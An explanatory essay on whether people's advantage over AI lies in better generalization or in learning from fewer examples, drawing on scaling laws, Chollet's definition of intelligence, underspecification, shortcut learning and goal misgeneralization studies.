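# Is the human advantage over AI better generalization, or just learning from fewer examples?

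## What does it mean to say that people generalize better, not just learn from fewer examples?

Generalization is the ability to perform well on cases that played no part in learning. Sample efficiency is a measure of how few examples, or rounds of trial and error, a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. A child who can name a giraffe after seeing one picture has learned efficiently. If the child then recognizes a giraffe lying down behind a fence, the child has also generalized. People appear to be better at both than artificial neural networks, the layered statistical models behind almost all current AI. Researchers disagree about how large the advantage is and which ability it lies in.

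Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, estimated in the June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person takes in about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) by adulthood, while leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Some researchers think such comparisons exaggerate the difference. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, attributes much of the apparent gap to the decades of experience that people bring to a new task and an untrained network lacks.

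Others reply that a person given the same data as a model would still come away with more useful knowledge, so the number of examples isn't the important difference. In the discussion under the LessWrong post, the researcher Steven Byrnes made the related point that no existing general-purpose algorithm could train on the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books and then learn to drive in 30 hours. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who later founded Safe Superintelligence, said in November 2025 that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

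### Inside and outside the training data

A model learns from a finite set of examples drawn from a training distribution, which determines what kinds of cases appear and how often. Photographs of cows come mostly from farms, so a large collection of them contains a lot of grass. Developers usually test a model on a random portion of the collection held out from training. Those pictures also contain a lot of grass, so a high score on them is weak evidence of how well the model will handle a cow on a beach.

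The beach picture is out-of-distribution, meaning it comes from conditions that differ systematically from those of the training data. *Contextures* (2025) defines the problem of out-of-distribution generalization as whether a model that learned from one distribution can still perform well on another. The difference may be mild, as when a shopkeeper moves from the day shift to the night shift and meets the same kinds of customer in different proportions. *Contextures* calls the equivalent change for a model a subpopulation shift. Other shifts introduce kinds of cases that were absent from the training data.

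For language models the boundary is harder to draw. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) represents their training data as a weighted mixture,

$$P_{\text{pre}} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \alpha_j P_j,$$

where each $P_j$ is one source, such as web pages or computer code, and $\alpha_j$ is its share of the whole. Users then apply the model to some other distribution $Q$. A broad mixture covers more of $Q$ in advance. But $Q$ can differ from the mixture in many ways besides subject matter: a new dialect, a new law, an unfamiliar software tool, a much longer document. *From Approximation to Emergence* even counts the scoring rule as part of the distribution. If a stricter grader replaces a lenient one, a model's score may fall although its answers have not changed at all.

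A model learns from this mixture during pretraining, when developers expose it to billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio over weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This stage is roughly like a general education. Developers then fine-tune the model, which is similar to giving a doctor specialist training. They train it further on a smaller set of data, such as radiological images, changing its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network. Fine-tuning usually requires hundreds or thousands of examples, according to Google's glossary for developers.

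In-context learning means putting a few examples in the model's input without changing its weights. In Google's example, the input pairs France with EUR and the United Kingdom with GBP, then gives India alone, and the model has to continue the pattern. The model may therefore have needed two examples, a thousand or several trillion, depending on whether we count only those in the input or also some or all of its training data.

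A learner's prior is what it brings to a task before seeing the task's data. Someone who picks up an unfamiliar video game already expects things to fall, ladders to be for climbing and keys to open doors. Priors can come from evolution, earlier experience or design. Any choice of architecture, for example, gives a neural network a prior.

A shortcut is a rule that relies on an incidental cue, so it works on the training data but fails when that cue no longer predicts the right answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows how one arises in a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit those pictures: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels,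 since the moons were smaller. The network learned to use position. It did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when the researchers moved the shapes. A convolutional network's design makes it look for the same pattern everywhere in an image, and this prior would have prevented the shortcut.

People and animals take shortcuts as well. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint, though researchers first thought they were seeing fine differences in colour. They also imagine two history students, Alice, who has spent weeks trying to understand Hannibal's campaigns, and Bob, who memorized the chapter the night before. Bob gets the better mark because the multiple-choice exam asks about the number of elephants, which he can answer from memory.

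### Sutskever's two students

Sutskever's remark comes from an interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. The discussion began with the puzzle that models were doing very well on hard tests, yet their economic effect lagged far behind and they made strange mistakes in ordinary use. Sutskever described a coding model that, when told about a bug, fixes it but introduces another, then brings back the first when told about the second.

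Sutskever suggested that part of the explanation is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good outputs. Developers choose the practice tasks for this stage, and they may take ideas from the tests they want the model to do well on. If the model also generalizes poorly, it will do better on those tests than in actual use.

Sutskever's main illustration in the interview compares two students. One wants to be the best competitive programmer, practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and memorizes the techniques. The other finds the contests appealing, practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever asked which would have the better career. Patel picked the second student, and Sutskever agreed. He said that models are like the first student, but more extreme, because developers train them on every contest problem they can find and on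 generated variations of those problems.

The student with 100 hours needed less practice and also ended up with the more useful ability, so the story can't show which of these advantages matters, or whether they are the same thing. It also compares two people of different talent, so we can't tell whether 10,000 hours of drill would have done the gifted student any harm. When Patel asked what the gifted student had been doing before those 100 hours, Sutskever answered that such students have "it", and recalled one from his own undergraduate days. His answer names the difference between the students without explaining it.

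Patel then asked two separate questions. The first was why models need so much more data than people. The second was why, regardless of the amount of data, it is so much harder to teach a model what one wants than to teach a person. A senior researcher trains junior colleagues by talking with them, showing them code and thinking aloud. The junior colleagues pick up the approach without a special curriculum or an automatically checkable reward at each step. Patel acknowledged that the two problems might be related.

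Sutskever replied mostly with an argument about priors. He said evolution may have prepared people so well for seeing, hearing and moving that their speed in those areas reveals little about how they learn. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. If people learn quickly and reliably even there, Sutskever argued, they "might have just better machine learning, period". He called human robustness "staggering" and suggested that learners correct themselves using an inner sense of how well they are doing, which AI researchers would call a value function. He also wondered whether it is hard to give AI systems human values because they generalize unreliably. He said he had opinions about the missing principle but would not discuss them publicly, and he conceded that human neurons may compute more than researchers assume.

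The argument from recent skills rules out inherited knowledge of algebra as an explanation, but not knowledge a person gained earlier in life. A student who opens a first programming textbook at eighteen already has language, counting, recipes and the rules of games to build on. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, name strong common-sense priors, "through evolution, experience, or both", as a major reason why people learn from little data and also seem to cope with data unlike any they have met. If that is right, sample efficiency and generalization have a common source, and a learner with poorer priors would be worse at both. Sutskever offered no measurements that could settle this, and he was speaking about the models of 2025.

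### Three claims that can come apart

"People generalize better" is too loose to test because it combines three claims: people's performance drops less when conditions change (robustness), what they learn in one domain helps them more in another (transfer), and they more often learn the rule the teacher intended, where models learn a shortcut. Ilievski and colleagues report a similar division from psychology, between forming a general schema from instances, applying it to other situations, and reshaping it to fit a new context. Roughly, learning the intended rule depends on forming the right schema, robustness on applying it widely, and transfer on reshaping it.

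To test robustness, one could show photographs of animals in fog to a person and a model that identify the same animals equally well in clear photographs. If the model's accuracy fell much more than the person's, that would support the claim that people generalize better, while equal drops would count against it. The equal start matters because a model that was already worse on clear photographs would probably be worse in fog too, and that gap wouldn't show how well it handles the change in conditions.

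The fog also has to be unfamiliar to both the person and the model, which is hard to arrange. An adult has seen plenty of fog, and a model may have been trained on thousands of foggy pictures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there is little public information about how developers build their models, so outsiders often cannot check.

The choice of test can also bias the comparison. Geirhos and colleagues say a good out-of-distribution test should have a clear shift, have a well-defined intended solution, and be hard for most current models. Requiring that the test be hard for models makes sense when looking for their weaknesses, but it makes a comparison with people unfair because nobody chose the items to be hard for people.

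A learner can be competent in two domains without any transfer between them. A model may draft contracts and write software because its developers trained it separately on each. *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes much recent progress this way, with AI companies adding common tasks to the training distribution and using hundreds of human experts or more per skill to write examples and grading criteria. To test for transfer, researchers can train a learner in one domain, withhold practice in another, and measure whether performance in the second improves. Larger gains for people than for models would support the claim that people generalize better. Small human gains would weaken it, as would equal gains by models in domains left out of their extra training. However, it is hard to find a domain that is truly new to a model with broad pretraining.

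Testing the claim about rules requires items where the cue and the rule give different answers, such as a star in a corner where only moons appeared before. The claim gains support if people answer "star" and models answer "moon". It loses support if models follow the shape, or if people follow the position as often as models do. Ordinary test questions cannot settle this, because shape and position both give the right answer on them. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise researchers not to credit a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its score. Bob's exam result suggests that the same caution should apply to people.

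Nothing in the star and moon pictures made shape the correct rule; people favour it because of what they already know about objects. A network that classifies the pictures by position has learned a rule that also fits its data. Geirhos and colleagues describe such cases as a failure to generalize "in the intended direction" rather than a failure to generalize. The human advantage here could therefore come from priors that suit human purposes rather than from a better method of learning.

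A result on one claim does not automatically carry over to the others. A model can fail in fog because the fog hides the animal, without having learned any shortcut. It can also pass a robustness test while relying on a shortcut, as long as the change leaves the cue in place. For example, the network that sorts stars from moons by position would do perfectly well if only the colour of the sky changed.

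## Why do some researchers think the gap in sample count is small or closing?

Samuel Knoche's *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* accepts that leading models train on far more text than a person ever hears or reads. But it attributes most of this difference to unfair comparisons and to choices that AI companies make for economic reasons. It argues that developers could mostly close the rest with existing methods, though usually by using more computation on each example.

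### What people and models bring to a task

Many of the most striking comparisons are between experienced people and untrained networks. Knoche illustrates how much the experience helps with an experiment in which people took more than ten times as long to finish a video game when its objects no longer looked familiar.

Counting words also leaves out everything else a child sees, hears and touches. Knoche uses measurements of nerve cells in the retina to estimate that a 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is roughly 15 times the information in a large 2026 text collection, so by this measure the child has had more data than a model trained on that text.

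Patel and Byrnes both reply that people who lack a sense are just as intelligent. Byrnes estimates that vision supplies more than 99% of the sensory data that reaches the brain, yet people blind from birth do as well as anyone on tasks that don't need sight. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel adds the example of deaf people who learn language only by signing and reading. This is a good answer to the bit count, because losing most of the bits does so little harm. It is weaker as an estimate of how little language a person needs, because Patel assumes that deaf people take in far fewer words than hearing people but gives no figure for signed conversation, which is also language.

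Evolution might count as a kind of pretraining. Patel objects that the human genome is too small to store a trained brain. It holds about three gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Patel thinks evolution more likely found good settings and goals for learning, and that people still acquire the equivalent of weights during their lives. Knoche largely agrees that evolution alone explains little until someone says what the genome contributes, and suggests built-in drives such as curiosity as one candidate.

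It would be fairer to compare an educated person with a pretrained model. Knoche notes that a leading language model can often learn an invented notation from one example, use unfamiliar software after reading its documentation once, and adopt a programming team's conventions within a session. The model can do this because pretraining has already given it the concepts it needs, much as a child can learn "zebra" from one sighting because they already know what a horse is.

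Patel thinks pretrained models are still bad at learning whole skills. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. But to train models, data companies recruit people to turn old files into polished Word documents, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to write up market research. During reinforcement learning, a model may attempt one practice problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student would do it once or twice. Firms that provide such data and practice tasks earn billions of dollars a year.

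Knoche argues that developers use so much data because internet text is abundant, so they have had little reason to get more out of each page. This explains the heavy use of web text better than the heavy use of expert data, which is so expensive that a company would save a great deal if it could manage with a tenth as much. Still, Knoche and Patel may both be right about what they describe. A model could pick up a notation in seconds but need an enormous number of examples to become reliable at a profession.

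### Practice inside a learned world

Knoche attributes part of the remaining gap to the lack of model-based reinforcement learning. A learner that uses this method builds a world model, which predicts what will happen after each possible action, and can then practise inside those predictions instead of trying everything for real. Knoche's main evidence that this saves data comes from two game-playing systems.

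*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that compresses the game screen into an internal state and predicts the next state and reward for any action. Before each move, it samples several actions, simulates where they lead and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. It also uses its current world model to re-estimate how good each past situation was, so early play remains useful after the agent has improved.

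The researchers tested it on Atari 100k, a set of 26 arcade games that allows 100,000 decisions per game, or about two hours of play. They scaled the results so that random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. The agent's mean was 2.428 and its median 1.286. A few huge wins explain most of the difference between those figures; on Breakout alone the scaled score is nearly 14. The agent beat the human score on 15 of the 26 games and did terribly on some of the others:

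| Game | Human score | EfficientZero V2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Asterix | 8,503 | 61,810 |
| Breakout | 30.5 | 400.1 |
| Seaquest | 42,055 | 1,974 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 99.8 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 0 |

Its successes were mostly on fast games with frequent rewards. Knoche says the failures are mostly on games with rare rewards or large spaces to explore, where people have a better idea of what to look for. On the fast games, at least, an untrained network can succeed after two hours of real play.

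Minecraft is harder, because a player has to gather wood, craft a series of better tools and dig deep before finding a diamond. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to do this without letting it play the game during training. The agent first learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play to predict the next video frames given a player's mouse and keyboard actions. The researchers then trained it to imitate useful parts of the recordings and to predict rewards. Finally, it practised by reinforcement learning inside its own predictions of the game.

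In 1,000 one-hour trials in the real game, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. It was the first agent to find diamonds after learning only from recordings. It also did much better than an earlier OpenAI agent trained on about 270,000 hours of video.

Experienced players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond. That excludes the time they spent learning the game, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2,541 hours of recordings. But the recordings amount to more than 100 days of continuous play, and after training on them the agent succeeded seven times in a thousand. Dreamer 4 is good evidence that world models need less data than earlier agents, but it doesn't show that they have caught up with people.

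Byrnes objected that counts of this kind leave out most of an agent's experience, and gave the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing itself. Byrnes put the number of games at 40 million. Even if AlphaZero needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have played the rest "in its head", Byrnes would still consider the 40 million a very important fact about how it learns. People rehearse in their heads too, but they notice little of their surroundings while doing so, and their imagined practice has to fit into the same lifetime as their real practice, while a computer can add as much as its owner will pay for.

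Which count to use depends on the purpose. For someone training a robot that might break things, it makes sense to count only real attempts, because imagined practice does no damage. For judging whether an algorithm learns as well as a brain does, Byrnes's count seems fairer. It would be less fair if people also unconsciously ran large numbers of fast simulations, as another commenter suggested, but Byrnes found that implausible.

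### How much data could a bigger model save?

Knoche also argues from the size of the brain. It has roughly 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If each synapse counts as one parameter, or adjustable weight, the brain is about 15 times larger than a leading model rumoured to have 10 trillion parameters. The number of parameters equivalent to one synapse is highly uncertain. But larger networks tend to need less data, in language and in other areas. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which describes the predecessor of Dreamer 4, reports that larger versions performed better and learned from less experience.

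Patel argues that size can't be enough, using a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted to the results of several hundred training runs:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. $N$ is the model's number of parameters, and $D$ is the number of tokens in its training data. $E$ is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since text is not perfectly predictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from limited model size and limited data.

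Training cost is roughly proportional to $N \times D$. For a fixed budget, the best model is the one for which shifting a little computation from size to data, or back, no longer lowers the loss. That happens when

$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

so at this compute-optimal point the size term is $\beta/\alpha$ times the data term. Now suppose the model becomes infinitely large. The size term disappears, and the data term can grow by the same amount without changing the loss. If $D'$ is the smaller amount of data that the infinite model needs, then

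$$\frac{B}{D'^{\beta}} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}} \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$, which gives a saving of about 8.5 times, presumably the source of Patel's "factor of ~10". Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected values, $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$, give a saving of about 7.1 times. Uncertainty about how the original researchers counted parameters doesn't seem to matter much either. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tried three interpretations, and the key results held under all of them.

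A model 15 times larger, to match Knoche's estimate for the brain, would need only about 4 times less data under either set of values, while Patel puts the human advantage at thousands to millions of times.

The calculation assumes that the model starts at the compute-optimal point. Companies often train smaller models on far more data than that because small models are cheaper to run, and these models would gain more from being larger. For a model trained on ten times the optimal amount of data, the same formula gives a maximum saving of about 29 times, which is a substantial correction to Patel's figure but still far below a thousand.

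A bigger worry is that the formula is least reliable for very large models trained on little data, which is the brain's situation. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter because their losses were higher than the formula predicted. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) also found that the formula's errors grow as size and data become more unbalanced. They raised the sum of the size and data terms to a power, which lets the effect of each depend on the other. The derivation above still works, but the fitted exponents change. On two sets of training runs, their version gives maximum savings of about 7.7 and 2.7 times, compared with about 14 and 8 times for the older formula.

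### Changing the recipe

All these exponents describe ordinary language models trained on most of their text about once. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that raising the exponents should be a goal of future methods. So the calculation limits how much increasing model size can help with this kind of training, and other kinds may need much less data.

Some training methods already learn more from limited data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on computation. The researchers repeated the data, tuned the penalties that discourage a network from memorizing, enlarged the models and combined the predictions of several trained separately. They estimated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to do as well, even with unlimited computation. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reached a factor of 10 within a few weeks.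 Its group of models, with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on 100 million tokens and matched the performance that normally takes a billion.

If the 5.17-fold saving multiplied with the roughly eightfold saving from size, the total would be about 40-fold. Nobody has shown that the two multiply, and the size formula doesn't cover data that a model sees many times. Still, this is a lot of progress on a problem that developers had little reason to work on while new text was plentiful.

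Developers may also be able to give models useful priors without human data. Knoche describes an experiment in which Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model on patterns from grids of cells that change according to hidden rules. The model then learned ordinary text, mathematics or code about 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than one trained from scratch. This warm-up worked better than one using ten times as many tokens of web text, perhaps because it trained the model to infer rules from context.

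*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes a more radical approach, in which extremely large networks learn in very big steps from small, diverse and heavily filtered datasets. This is meant to make them generalize as people do and also need less data. Byrnes accepts that the brain could in principle be something like an enormous language model, but doesn't believe it is, because brains keep learning throughout life and their circuits look nothing like a language model's layers.

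### Do these arguments also answer the claim about generalization?

The loss $L$ measures prediction on the same mixture of text that the model trained on, so neither side's scaling-law argument shows how well a model handles unfamiliar situations. Two models with equal loss could perform very differently on a new dialect or in an unfamiliar job. However, the recipe in *Pre-training under infinite compute* improved results on separate benchmarks by 9%, which is mild evidence that getting more from each token also produces more usable knowledge.

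EfficientZero V2 is trained and tested on the same game, so its scores don't measure transfer. Dreamer 4 is more informative. Hafner and colleagues trained a version on videos from all of Minecraft but removed the record of mouse and keyboard actions for the Nether and the End, two regions that look very different from the ordinary world. The model had to predict the effect of a key press there from what it had learned elsewhere. On two measures of how closely its predicted frames matched the real ones, it got 76% and 80% of the benefit of having the actions for every region. However, its training data still included plenty of footage of both regions. When the researchers left that footage out, the model predicted scenes in the Nether poorly.

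Quick in-context learning also doesn't settle whether people generalize better than models. A model that follows a team's programming conventions for an afternoon may or may not apply them sensibly to a case they don't cover.

The argument about experience and priors implies that richer training should also help models generalize to unfamiliar conditions. But it explains a human advantage without showing that the advantage has disappeared. In reply to Byrnes, Knoche conceded that some algorithmic ideas are still missing, especially for world models whose knowledge transfers to new situations.

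Patel's essay is about sample counts, but its evidence on expert data is partly evidence about transfer. If developers need hundreds of experts for each new skill, what the model learned from previous skills can't be helping it much. A model that transferred more would need fewer examples for the next skill, so better generalization would improve sample efficiency.

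## Can quality of generalization be separated from sample count?

Two learners that train on the same examples and get the same score on the usual test can still behave very differently when conditions change. Some researchers nevertheless treat generalizing well and needing few examples as one ability. If a learner that generalizes better needs fewer examples, then counting examples might be a way to measure generalization.

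### Why they might be one ability

Researchers normally measure sample efficiency on cases the learner hasn't seen, so memorizing the examples isn't enough. A learner with fewer examples has to generalize more from each one. For example, a child who has heard "walked", "jumped" and "called" may say "blicked" as the past tense of the made-up verb "blick". The child has gone from three examples to a rule that covers thousands of verbs.

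Learning a single task quickly can't show that a learner generalizes well, because a programmer could have built in the rule for that task. A program with the past-tense rule built in, for example, needs no examples. But nobody can build in the answers to thousands of tasks they haven't thought of, so a learner that picks all of them up quickly must generalize well. *The sample efficiency black hole* (Patel, 2026) gives sample efficiency as one definition of intelligence. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs puzzle and game contests for AI systems, defines artificial general intelligence as a system that can match how efficiently people learn.

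There is also some indirect evidence that the abilities go together. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) reports that when different models' accuracy on shifted data is plotted against their accuracy on familiar data, the points usually fall on a single straight line, and that models very rarely do better on shifted data than the line predicts. So whatever makes a model more accurate on familiar data usually helps on shifted data too. However, this finding is about accuracy, and a model can become more accurate simply by training on more data.

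### Chollet's definition

ARC Prize takes its definition from its co-founder François Chollet, who set it out in the 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can "buy" as much of it as they like with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. Intelligence, on this view, is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Without the weights for the value of each task and the likelihood of each course of training, the formula is roughly

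$$\text{intelligence} \;\propto\; \underset{\text{tasks in scope}}{\text{average}}\left[\frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}\right].$$

Chollet puts the three quantities inside the brackets on the same scale by comparing each with the length of the shortest computer program that solves the task to the required standard.

**Priors** are the share of that solution the learner has at the start. **Experience** is the relevant new information it receives in training. It differs from the number of examples because a second copy of a picture adds no information once the learner has absorbed the first.

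**Generalization difficulty** is the share of the solution that is missing from the shortest program that handles the training cases. For the network that sorted stars from moons, the shortest such program might use position. The difficulty is 0 if the test pictures have the same layout, because that program solves them too, but close to 1 if the shapes move and the program becomes useless. **Scope** is the range of tasks in the average, such as board games alone or everything a person might have to learn.

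Suppose two learners master a task with a difficulty of 1. Learner A starts with 0.2 of the solution and receives 1.0 of experience, so its score under Chollet's definition is 1/(0.2 + 1.0), or about 0.83. Learner B starts with 0.6 and receives 0.8, so its score is 1/(0.6 + 0.8), or about 0.71. B needed less experience but scores lower because it started with much more of the solution. Chollet's definition treats intelligence as a kind of efficiency, but it doesn't support using a raw sample count to measure it.

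Nobody can calculate these scores for a person or a large model. No general method can find the shortest program for a task, and nobody knows how much of a solution a brain or a pretrained network already contains. It is also unclear when experience begins, since Knoche, in the discussion under *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, counted a teenager's driving practice as mere fine-tuning. Someone also has to choose the scope of tasks, and a scope that suits people will make them look intelligent.

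In practice, researchers try to hold some of the terms constant. Chollet's ARC puzzles give every solver a few examples and are meant to require only basic knowledge, such as what an object is. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes games scored on action efficiency, which is how many moves a player needs to complete an unfamiliar level, compared with how many people need. The comparison uses only a person's first attempt at a game, to exclude memorized solutions. Action efficiency is a reasonable measure of experience within the game, but it leaves out what the player knew beforehand and how much computation went into each move.

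The announcement nevertheless concludes that "Intelligence is efficiency." *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, makes a weaker claim that seems easier to defend: efficient learning is a sign of intelligence, but intelligence probably doesn't reduce to it.

### When the data fits more than one rule

The case for separating the two starts with training data that fit both a shortcut and the intended rule, like the star and moon pictures. More of the same data doesn't help, because every new example also fits both rules. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) makes this point with a simple statistical model where reliable and unreliable features predict the label in the same way throughout training.

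D'Amour and colleagues named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Developers often treat such models as interchangeable, but the models may behave very differently when deployed.

One of the paper's illustrations is a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows roughly as

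$$I(t) \approx I_0\, e^{(\beta - 1/D)\,t},$$

where $\beta$ is the number of people each infected person infects per day and $D$ is how many days they remain infectious. The early case counts reveal only the difference $\beta - 1/D$. For example, $\beta = 0.5$ with $D = 4$ and $\beta = 0.35$ with $D = 10$ both give a growth rate of 0.25 per day. But each person infects 2 others in the first epidemic and 3.5 in the second, so the share of the population infected at the peak is about 15% in one and 36% in the other. More precise early counts would not help anyone choose between them. A separate measurement of how long people stay infectious would.

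D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in deep learning by training copies of a model that differed only in their random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. Image classifiers with almost the same accuracy on ordinary test pictures differed much more on pixelated ones. Models for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera not used in training. Language models differed in how much they relied on gender stereotypes to work out whom a pronoun referred to. Within each group, the models were trained on the same number of examples, so sample count can't explain why some generalized better than others.

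The problem also makes it harder to tell which method is better. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) cites an estimate that 86% of medical image classification papers had more than a 5% probability of claiming a false improvement. That estimate doesn't include differences between seeds, which increase the amount of evidence a researcher needs.

A model can learn from very few examples under familiar conditions and still fail outside them. *SSA* (2025) describes small transformers, the type of network behind language models, that learned to infer a linear function from a few points in their input. They did this well for functions like those in training, but their errors grew sharply as the test functions became more varied. This happened with every architecture the researchers tried.

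### A worked example

Suppose a learner sorting pictures of stars and moons is choosing between a shortcut rule based on position and the true rule, based on shape. The learner initially favours the shortcut by 1,000 to 1, perhaps because position is easier to detect. Ten percent of the labels are wrong.

When position and shape agree, both rules predict the same label, so the example leaves the odds unchanged. When they conflict, a correct label has a 90% chance under the true rule and a 10% chance under the shortcut. It therefore shifts the odds by a factor of 9 towards the true rule. After $k$ such conflicts,

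$$\frac{\text{odds for the shortcut}}{\text{odds for the true rule}} = \frac{1000}{9^k}.$$

Three conflicts leave the shortcut slightly ahead, at 1,000 to 729. A fourth makes the true rule the favourite by about 6.6 to 1. How many examples the learner needs to see depends on how rare the conflicts are:

| Share of examples that conflict | Examples needed for four conflicts | Shortcut's score on an ordinary test | Shortcut's score if half the test cases conflict |
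|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 80 | 86% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 4,000 | 89.92% | 50% |
| None | Never happens | 90% | 50% |

The true rule scores 90% on all of these tests because a tenth of the test labels are wrong too. When conflicts are very rare, the ordinary test is almost useless for telling the rules apart, since a difference of 0.08 percentage points would be smaller than the random variation in a 10,000-question test. In the last column the difference is 40 points.

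These counts assume that all four conflicting labels are correct. A wrong label shifts the odds back by a factor of 9, so the learner needs five conflicting labels on average, which means 100 or 5,000 examples.

A second learner updates in the same way but starts out favouring the shortcut by only 10 to 1. It needs two correctly labelled conflicts, or about 40 examples if 5% of them conflict. A third learner that favours shape from the start needs none. All three use the same learning method and differ only in their priors, so comparing only the counts could wrongly suggest that the third has the best method.

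### Shortcuts in real training

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) created a similar situation in CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved its behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they were.

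Real networks don't necessarily abandon a shortcut as readily as the learner in the worked example. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a larger and larger region around the corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though it had by then seen plenty of evidence against going straight to the corner.

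In another maze, the agent's target was always a yellow line during training, so that colour and shape always appeared together. When the agent later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, the researchers reported that it chose the gem 89% of the time. As with the stars and moons, nothing in the training made either choice correct.

A good prior can itself take a lot of data to acquire. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) pretrained versions of the language model RoBERTa on 1 million to 1 billion words, then fine-tuned them on examples that fitted both a grammatical rule and a superficial one. The models could represent the grammatical features after fairly little pretraining, but they needed far more before they relied on them rather than the superficial ones. The standard version, pretrained on about 30 billion words, did this with some regularity. Counting only the fine-tuning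 examples would leave out most of the data needed to reach this result.

The same issue arises when a model learns from examples in its input. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) tested GPT-3 models on examples whose labels could be explained by either of two features. The models were much more likely to generalize by sentiment than by punctuation, for instance. That bias would help a user who wanted to sort reviews by sentiment but hinder one who cared about punctuation.

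### Does saving examples make a model more robust?

*Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) directly tested the connection between sample efficiency and robustness on 14 datasets covering three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, judging whether a review is positive, and finding the answer to a question in a passage. Among models with equal accuracy on familiar data, a model counted as more sample-efficient if it needed fewer training examples to reach that accuracy, and as more robust if it did better on data from other sources.

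| Change to the model | Effect on examples needed | Effect on average robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Larger pretrained model | Fewer on all three tasks | Better only on reviews |
| More pretraining text | Fewer on all three tasks | Better on sentence pairs and reviews |
| Fine-tuning with the task worded as a prompt (two tasks tested) | Fewer when training data was scarce | Better when training data was scarce |

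In one case, larger models were less robust. After training on single sentences from film reviews, they learned from fewer sentences and did better on other single sentences, but they did no better than smaller ones on reviews of a paragraph or more.

Liu and colleagues concluded that the two are "different axes of improvement". Their models were small by 2026 standards, and they didn't test in-context learning, so the two abilities may be more closely connected in current systems. But the results show that developers can improve one without improving the other.

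A defender of the single-ability view can reply that these experiments measured efficiency too narrowly. If the required performance includes handling long reviews, or coins in the middle of the level, then a learner that never reaches it needs infinitely many examples, so sample count does capture the failure. This reply works only because it includes the changed conditions in the test. Without them, a low count may just mean that the learner's prior suited the training data, and a prior that favors a shortcut can suit that data very well.

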